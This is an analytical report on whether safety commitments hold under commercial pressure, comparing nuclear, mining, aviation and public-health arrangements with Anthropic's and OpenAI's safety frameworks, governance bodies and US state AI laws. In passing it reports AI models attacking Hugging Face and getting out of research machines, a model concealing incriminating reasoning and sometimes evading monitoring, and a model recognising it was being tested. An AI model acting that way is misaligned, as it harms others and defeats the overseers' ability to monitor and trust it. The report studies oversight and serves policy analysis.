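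INPO's board consists of the institute's head and its members' chief executives, who could weaken the institute if enough of them wanted to but have kept it going through deregulation and competition. INPO reports that the median plant now produces more than 93% of the electricity it could, and that industrial accidents are close to their lowest rate ever. INPO is assessing its own work here, and it doesn't deserve all the credit. The NRC inspected the same plants throughout, and Hausman's research suggests that owners in competitive markets had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns.

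The system was too slow at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's board that senior management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure was much more effective after the regulator closed the plant.

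Another failure came to light in 2002 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in time. The NRC's inspector general found that the regulator had let the plant postpone an inspection largely to reduce the cost to its owner, so outside regulators can give way to financial pressure too.

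INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant workers will speak frankly, but this prevents independent researchers from checking whether a poor score leads to fewer accidents. If INPO learns that an operator has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO must still make sure that the NRC finds out.

### Money held outside the company

Dismantling a nuclear reactor costs hundreds of millions of dollars and earns nothing. The expense comes decades after the plant opens, when the owner may be short of money or no longer exist. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning* therefore requires owners to show in advance how they will pay. Most use a trust, which must be separate from the company's assets and outside its administrative control.

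The rule sets the minimum by formula. For a large reactor of the most common American type, the minimum is

$105 million × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B).

The $105 million is in 1986 prices. L, E and B are the factors by which the costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste have risen since then. For illustration, if labour and energy cost three times as much and burial ten times as much, the bracket comes to 4.54 and the owner needs about $477 million. Owners have to update the figure every year and report on their funds at least every two years, and they can't argue in a bad year that the amount was only a goal.

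According to *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (Kock, 2026), the decommissioning trusts for 94 operating reactors held about $84 billion at the end of 2024, and the NRC found no shortfalls. The trusts for 23 reactors already in decommissioning held another $11.5 billion.

The bankruptcy of FirstEnergy Solutions in 2018 put the trusts under pressure. The company owned all or most of four reactors, including Davis-Besse, and planned to close them by 2021, years earlier than the dates their trusts were based on. *NRC Reviewing Petition on FirstEnergy’s Nuclear Decommissioning Funds* (Stang, 2018) reported that, by the company's latest figures, the trusts held $1.73 billion in total against an estimated cost of $2.08 billion. Davis-Besse had more than it needed, but one reactor at Beaver Valley had only $286.6 million of an estimated $481.9 million. An NRC spokesman said the regulator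 would make sure the trusts stayed untouched.

They did, and the company came out of bankruptcy in 2020. The reactors stayed open, so nobody learned whether the trusts could have paid for early closure. The case is good evidence that a trust can keep money safe from a company's creditors, but it doesn't show that the amount is always enough.

People can still misuse a trust's money once they start to withdraw it. *Assessment of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Decommissioning Trust Fund Oversight* (Nuehring, 2025) describes four violations that NRC inspectors found in 2023 and 2024. A company that dismantles reactors had spent $266,000 from four trusts on things other than decommissioning. This is tiny beside $11.5 billion, but the true total may be larger, because the NRC's financial staff mainly check whether a trust holds enough and seldom examine what the owner bought. Of the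 62 yearly reports that Nuehring's team could analyse, 11 showed costs above the estimate without explanation.

The regulator can also loosen the rules openly. In 2019 the NRC let the new owner of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts use the plant's trust for storing spent fuel and restoring the site, which the rules would otherwise have forbidden. Massachusetts challenged the decision in court. Owners have to request such exceptions, which gives opponents a chance to object.

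### When the company guarantees itself

American law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide a financial guarantee in case they don't. Most pay an insurer to provide the guarantee or hand over collateral such as cash. Some states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay from its own funds. Self-bonds made up $1.2 billion of the $10.2 billion in guarantees that regulators held in 2017, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

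Companies had to pass financial tests to use self-bonds. For example, a company could qualify with a net worth of at least $10 million, and its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. When federal officials approved the system in 1983, some coal companies looked so sound that bankruptcy seemed unlikely. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt while holding about $2 billion in self-bonds.

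In 2015 Wyoming ruled that one of these companies no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt without doing so. Wyoming could have stopped the mining, but this would have cut off the income that might pay for restoring the land. The state let the company keep mining without a valid guarantee in return for a priority claim on $61 million, about 15% of the original self-bond.

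The company replaced the bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the order. The other two companies had also replaced their self-bonds or were expected to. The public seems to have avoided a large loss, but only because the companies found new guarantees while reorganising their debts. A self-bond is worth least when the company is in trouble, which is when the state is most likely to need it.

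An outside guarantee can ensure that a promised sum gets paid, but someone still has to work out the right sum. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016, nearly all of them presumably backed by insurers or collateral. The money covered the cost of restoration in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Regulators did not yet know the outcome for the rest.

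### The Prevention Fund

Congress set up the Prevention and Public Health Fund in 2010, as part of the Affordable Care Act. Congress usually votes on money for public health programmes each year, but it wanted this fund to grow without a new vote. The law provided $500 million for 2010, rising in steps to $2 billion a year from 2015. The money could pay for work such as vaccination, helping smokers quit, and detecting infectious disease.

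In February 2012 Congress cut the Prevention Fund by $6.25 billion over nine years, 37% of the $16.75 billion it had scheduled for that period. The savings helped postpone a 27% cut in payments to doctors from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Doctors would have noticed the pay cut within weeks, and many might have stopped taking Medicare patients, but few people could have said which illnesses the fund would help them avoid.

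The government also used some of the remaining money for other purposes. In 2013 the Obama administration spent about $454 million of that year's $949 million to help people sign up for health insurance. In 2016 Congress took roughly another $3.5 billion from future years' funding to help pay for a law that supported medical research and drug development.

Money from the fund did not always increase total spending on prevention. Congress also used it to pay for existing programmes, including a long-standing grant to state health departments, which freed up money in the ordinary budget. Anyone who looked only at the fund's balance would have overestimated how much prevention spending had grown.

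The fund had clear amounts and dates, which OpenAI's compute promise lacked, but no outside trustee held any money. Congress had promised to spend future revenue, and a later Congress could withdraw the money by an ordinary vote. The long schedule made the fund a convenient target, because budget rules counted cuts to its future spending as savings that could pay for something else. The fund's broad purpose was another weakness, because the administration could justify using the money for insurance enrolment by arguing that insured people get more preventive care.

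### Randomly assigned inspections

Inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or complaint. A more normal year usually follows an unusually bad one, so injuries may fall after a visit even if the inspector achieved nothing. The economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) by studying a California programme that had chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random.

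One study compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the state could have inspected but did not. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, partly because an inspection can lead a company to keep fuller records and so seem more dangerous.

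Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections harmed employment, sales, credit ratings or company survival. A study of about 800 workplaces could miss a small loss of jobs, but the result contradicts the fear that routine inspections seriously damage a business.

The same three economists later studied a national programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of about 9%. They calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. Inspections are the best-supported arrangement here because two randomised comparisons found similar results. Both comparisons measured ordinary injuries, however, and an inspector who notices an unguarded saw might miss a slowly growing risk of an explosion.

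An employer can't cancel a government inspection, but the government can hire fewer inspectors. Inspectors also mostly enforce existing rules, so they would have less to enforce in a field where people haven't agreed on what good prevention looks like.

### Boeing's delegated staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturers' own employees approve designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The manufacturers' engineers also usually know the aircraft better than an outsider could.

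Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA, although Boeing decided their pay and promotion. The FAA used to appoint them individually. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them, while the FAA supervised the group as a whole. About 1,500 employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had only a few dozen staff.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a new flight-control system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. In its final report, published in September 2020, a House of Representatives committee found that several Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf had known about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the system, a result the pilot called catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that these employees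 had told the FAA.

The committee also published the results of a survey Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the delegated staff who answered, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing's system did not make sure these employees were independent enough.

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that let the FAA approve each appointment of delegated staff again and banned managers from interfering with their work. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly because an employee had pushed a delegated staff member to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, even though the staff member had already found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The law had not ended the pressure, but the FAA now learned of it and could punish it.

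Delegation does not always fail, and air travel became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. The danger at Boeing came from giving staff a duty to the regulator while their careers depended on managers who had aircraft to deliver.

### Features that seem to protect preventive work

The cases differ most in who could weaken the arrangement and in what that person stood to gain.

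| Arrangement | Who could weaken it | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Navy leaders and Congress | Standards slipped in the 1980s, then recovered |
| NASA's technical authority | NASA's administrator | The administrator overruled it in 2006 |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Its members, acting together | It was too slow at Peach Bottom |
| Decommissioning trusts | The regulator | They survived a bankruptcy |
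| Coal self-bonds | The company, by running out of money | Three large companies went bankrupt |
| Prevention Fund | Congress | It lost over a third of nine years' money |
| Random inspections | The government, by cutting staff | Injuries fell, with no detectable job losses |
| Boeing's delegated staff | Boeing's managers | Staff reported undue pressure |

Five features appear more often in the arrangements that held up:

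- **Separate control:** the people who hold the money or the power to stop work are not responsible for cost or schedule, and their careers don't depend on those who are.
- **A second signature:** nobody under pressure can undo the protection without asking someone else, and the request leaves a record.
- **A checkable requirement:** it names an amount, a date or a piece of evidence, and its purpose is narrow enough that other spending won't fit.
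- **An early price:** somebody checks regularly, and a bad result costs the company something before there is an accident.
- **A protective default:** if people disagree or evidence is missing, the submarine stays in port or the money stays in the trust.

SUBSAFE has all of these to some degree, and the decommissioning trusts have most. Self-bonds lack separate control and give little protection when the company is in trouble. The Prevention Fund shows that setting a clear amount does not protect funding if one body can reduce it by an ordinary vote. INPO is harder to explain, because the companies it judges also control it. It probably works because the operators share the cost of each other's failures and the NRC backs it up. Competitors that expected to gain from a rival's accident would have less reason to be strict.

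These features may look more reliable than they are. People study SUBSAFE because it lasted, and the Columbia board recommended it as a model for the same reason. Other organisations may have created equally independent safety offices that achieved little or closed without anyone noticing. A fair test would start with every such office founded in a given period and count how many still had their powers 20 years later. Only the inspection studies avoid this problem, because the inspectors visited workplaces chosen at random.

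Several of the successes also followed a disaster. The Navy created SUBSAFE soon after losing 129 people, and the nuclear industry founded INPO in response to the Three Mile Island accident. After such an event, the benefit of prevention is visible, and managers who would normally resist an independent authority may welcome one. Copying SUBSAFE's rules would not reproduce that support. But a disaster doesn't always lead to independent oversight. NASA set up a new safety office after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, yet 17 years later the board investigating the loss of Columbia found that NASA's safety staff still lacked independence.

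The decommissioning trusts are the most encouraging exception, because the NRC introduced its funding requirements in 1988 to cover a foreseeable cost. But many owners could pass that cost on to their customers through regulated electricity prices, so they gave up little by agreeing. A company that had to pay out of its own profits while its competitors did not would have had far more reason to resist.

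## Have the labs' own commitments held under pressure?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, and it had never announced a pause under that promise. OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached the highest danger level in its policy. Each company also has a body meant to hold its executives to account on safety, but neither body is publicly known to have used its powers to protect a safety team's staff, money or compute.

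### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modeled the framework's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which set the precautions for handling dangerous germs. Each ASL paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially increased the risk of someone using it to cause a catastrophe.

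In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the development of stronger models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for their level of capability. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this promise perhaps "the most notable aspect" of its policy.

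Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". It wrote in a footnote that competitors' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state coming close to causing a global catastrophe with AI. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

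The promise's one obvious weakness was that Anthropic's board could change any part of it after consulting the company's trustees. Anthropic was guaranteeing its own behaviour, as a coal company does with a self-bond.

By May 2025 Anthropic had already softened some of this. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still committed the company to pausing training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not ready. But the policy no longer included the pledge about finances, and Anthropic promised only to write and rehearse procedures for a pause. A new footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without comparable ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

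That same month, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into force for the first time and also narrowed them. According to its change log, the security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and now it excluded sophisticated insiders in general. The change was small, but Anthropic made it just as the requirement was falling due.

### What changed in February 2026

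Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
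| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent interim measures, or restrict the model and pause training | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| If a competitor is careless | No excuse for Anthropic | Anthropic may lower its safeguards and must acknowledge the risk | Anthropic may continue, and must explain why |
| Preparing for a pause | Manage plans and finances | Write and rehearse procedures | No specific promise |

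Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such a case for its own, it will delay until its precautions are as good as theirs.

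Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That situation is plausible, and it is the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. In February, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

The 2023 text required work to stop if safeguards were missing. Now work can continue if Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide that the benefits justify the risks. They must explain their reasoning in a public Risk Report every three to six months. If the argument depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the trustees must also approve it. Requiring this approval is an improvement on the May 2025 version, in which the two executives decided and then informed everyone else.

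Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, it wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in situations the two promises don't cover. It also narrowed its promise of unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance in February to at least 200 employees by July, with lightly redacted copies for the rest.

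### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Better studies took so long that stronger models had arrived by the time they finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards it had imagined for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting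 models from the most capable state hackers, which found that the highest standard of security was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it argued that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. That is a fair point in its favour. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was a reason.

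In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the new version of the policy as "basically giving up on hard commitments" about releases. He credits Anthropic with carrying out its ASL-3 safeguards and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, but thinks the requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient.

The argument about competitors is serious, but it was equally available in 2023, when Anthropic considered and rejected it in a footnote. The promise was easy to make then, because no model was close to needing safeguards the company couldn't build. This looks a lot like the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, in which a sincere promise becomes unattractive as the moment to keep it approaches. The RAND example also supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. It is a good reason to drop a promise about stopping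 state hackers, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause when the missing safeguards are ones the company could build by itself, given time.

Anthropic at least changed its promise openly and published its reasons before breaking it, whereas OpenAI never published a revision of its 20% compute promise.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The new version has two danger levels. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

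The April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

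These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's May 2025 footnote, which set no minimum relative to its competitor. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A lab could use the clause repeatedly, lowering its standards a little each time while keeping them slightly above those of a competitor whose standards were also falling.

In the main test of this clause so far, OpenAI justified releasing its Astra model by the strength of its own safeguards and did not rely on the clause.

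### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

Two events led to the slowdown. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
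|---|---|
| After the July attack | Stopped running its strongest models on research machines where they could execute code or reach the internet, then gradually restored this |
| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Was still holding back its largest planned training run |
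| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical; some smaller experimental runs remained on hold |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developers' software rewards success. This was the riskiest kind of training to leave running, because the models practise with real tools.

The pauses had different causes, which news coverage often treated as one. In its 1 September update, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack. The later restrictions on Astra came from the framework. The attack and the framework probably both contributed to the hold on the largest run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold mainly delayed those versions.

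OpenAI also halted only part of its development. It announced stricter controls and stopped the work that fell short of them. This is consistent with the framework if the new controls amounted to a standard for Critical models, but OpenAI did not say so in the announcement.

It is impossible to tell how much this delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not published a release date (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The release began 27 days after the warning.

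OpenAI has not said who decided on the delay. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he chooses decides, and the board's safety committee can reverse the decision. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. The government does not seem to have ordered the delay, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

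OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure in dollars or chips. It does report that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored. This compute is separate from OpenAI's 2023 promise, and the amount rises and falls with how much activity the company chooses to monitor.

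Safety research also got priority, which Superalignment never had. Many research projects had to move to more secure machines before they could resume, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. This priority covered only the order of the move and may not last, but OpenAI gave it while every team was waiting.

OpenAI also gave its staff a clearer power to stop dangerous activity. The monitoring software's most serious alarms go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. David Robinson described a training run that continued for two and a half hours after an alarm, but it is unclear whether that run came before or after the new rule.

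### How Astra came to be released

By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra was Critical. In tests the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping hackers, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

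A perfect score of this kind is encouraging but hard to interpret, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 once got one partly by recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

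OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to release it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers had access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities.

This is the best evidence that a safety framework can influence a lab under commercial pressure. OpenAI held back training and added safeguards that use a lot of compute. But the attack on Hugging Face had just made the danger visible to everybody. Without it, the same warning about Astra might have led to a much shorter delay, or to none. OpenAI also judged both how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were good enough. The framework delayed the work for some weeks, a real sacrifice but far less than the open-ended pause that Anthropic once promised.

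### OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023

Firing the chief executive is the strongest action anyone has taken against a lab's leadership. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said only that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted to remove him, left the board.

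A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for OpenAI concluded, according to the company's March 2024 summary, that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. People often remember the firing as a fight over safety, and safety was at least part of the background, since Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

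Nobody has reported that the board acted to get Superalignment the chips it was promised, even though Sutskever was both a director and the team's co-leader. The outcome of Altman's firing in November 2023 also showed that a board's legal power has little effect when nearly all the staff can quit. An alignment researcher in 2024 could not expect a new board to risk a mass resignation over a compute budget.

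### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Superalignment ended. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, the company made it an independent committee without Altman, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee's new powers included "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

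The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its new corporate structure. They made several conditions:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security questions, directors of the for-profit company must consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
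- Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These conditions fix some of the weaknesses of earlier promises. OpenAI can't quietly abolish the committee, and the chair has no duty to the shareholders. The committee's remit is also broad. Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

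But Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. So outsiders can't tell whether it often intervenes or approves everything. Some secrecy is reasonable, since managers may speak more frankly in private, and the nuclear operators' institute keeps its evaluations confidential for a similar reason. OpenAI could still publish how many releases the committee delays each year.

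The attorneys general did not set a minimum for safety staff, spending or compute. The committee could in principle refuse to approve a launch until a neglected team got its compute. There is no public sign that it has done so, and the two reorganisations of OpenAI's safety staff in the summer of 2026 went ahead.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its main power is to choose directors, and Anthropic designed it to eventually choose a majority of them. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

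Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust at first gave advice and received reports, but its role has grown since the February revision. Anthropic now needs the trustees' approval for any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. Since April, the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief them regularly.

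The trustees still can't veto a change to the policy itself. The board approves changes "in consultation with" them, so they could have objected to the removal of the pause promise but not directly blocked it. Their advice is not public, and there is no public sign that they have demanded a review or intervened over a safety team's budget.

The trustees' power over Anthropic's board may matter more than any of this. Directors appointed by the trustees might refuse to let a chief executive cut safety research, and outsiders would probably never hear about it. The subject may also never have come up. Anthropic has been growing fast and its best-known safety teams have survived, so the trust has had less need to protect safety work than OpenAI's committee has.

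### Few promises of staff, money or compute

Nearly all of these instruments govern the training or release of models. Promises about resources are rare and mostly vague. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected ASL-3 security to need about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or something close to it. This figure was not a quota, and it covered protecting models from theft, not alignment research. The 2026 versions of the policy omit the detailed list that contained this figure. The Responsible Scaling Officer must still oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry out the policy, but Anthropic does not define "sufficient".

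Since February, Anthropic has also had to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, and it openly grades its own progress. Anthropic says the roadmap is meant to force it to do work that is hard to get resources for because it "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". By 2 April it had met one of the original goals, launching a set of ambitious security research projects, and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them.

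### Can a launch requirement protect research?

A release threshold might still protect safety work indirectly. If a model can't launch without certain tests, the product team needs the testers, and a shortage of them visibly delays the launch. Anthropic says its policy had this effect, and that the need to meet ASL-3 before launching pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons.

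The strength of the effect depends on how likely the lab is to waive the requirement. Suppose that a week's delay to a launch costs a lab $100 million, that inadequate safety evidence would delay the launch by eight weeks, and that a research team would lower the chance of such a delay by 30 percentage points. If the lab never waives the requirement, the team is worth

0.30 × 8 × $100 million = $240 million

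to the product side alone, before counting any harm it prevents. If there is a 75% chance that the lab would waive the requirement and launch anyway, the team is worth only $60 million. A team that cost $100 million would pay for itself in the first case but not in the second. (All these figures are invented.)

This suggests that the February revision weakened the commercial case for alignment research, whether or not Anthropic would ever have paused. The 2023 policy acknowledged that showing a model was safe at the higher levels might "require research or technical breakthroughs." If Anthropic could not have trained its best models without those breakthroughs, its future revenue would have depended on alignment research, and even an executive who cared only about sales would have wanted to fund it. Under the revised policy, Anthropic can proceed without them by explaining its reasons.

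A launch requirement also favours the work needed for the next launch, which leaves staff less time to develop better tests. Anthropic's original policy required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. The company found that this led to rushed, lower-quality testing, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

Such requirements also don't protect against dangers that arise before a launch. OpenAI believes the safeguards its released products had in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But it had not applied the same safeguards to all of its research, where the models were running when they got out.

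## What do laws and outside money add?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI labs to publish and follow a safety framework. None of these laws specifies how much staff, money or compute a lab must put into safety. Labs that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to give the people who manage serious risks "appropriate" resources, including compute, but the code sets no minimum. Governments and charities also pay for safety research outside the labs, where lab executives can't move the researchers onto a product, but the sums are small compared with what the labs spend.

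### What the three states require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, security, outside assessment and the internal governance that ensures the company carries out the rest. A lab could describe its safety staffing and compute there, but it doesn't have to.

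SB 53 also covers some dangers that arise before a launch. A lab's framework must deal with the risks of using its models internally. The lab must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months, so it has a deadline to meet even in a quarter without a launch.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's framework duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the independent audits included in earlier drafts. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the law gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules.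 Since 2023, the department's cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers have required boards to confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources to security. A similar rule for AI labs would fill the gap in all three laws, though nobody has tested whether the department's new power allows one.

Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the lab's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible. An auditor could reasonably take this to include whether the head of safety has any bargaining power. Research on bank risk officers, whose standing mattered more than their title, suggests this would be worth checking. The law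 bans financial ties between the lab and the auditor, as well as fees that depend on the result. But the lab still chooses and pays the auditor, who has a reason to be lenient if they want next year's contract.

California and Illinois also protect safety staff who report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A tester whose team had lost the compute it needed to follow the framework could use this protection. Neither law lists outside evaluators among the people staff can safely tell, so neither clearly covers contacts like those with METR that featured in OpenAI's dismissals.

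The state laws may not last. According to Alston & Bird, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### When a lab weakens its own framework

All three states let a lab weaken its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the lab must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. About eight weeks after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. It published its reasons, which is all this rule requires.

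The rule makes it harder for a company to quietly drop a commitment. If OpenAI had put its 20% compute promise in a framework covered by SB 53, it would have had to keep the promise or publicly justify changing it. A company violates the law if it breaks its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

But the same rule gives labs a reason to promise less. A lab whose framework reserves 10,000 chips for alignment research risks a fine if it provides 5,000. It would be much harder to show that a lab had broken a promise of "sufficient resources." Since no state requires a figure, a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving one out. Illinois's auditors can't do much about this, because they check whether a lab follows its own framework, however weak.

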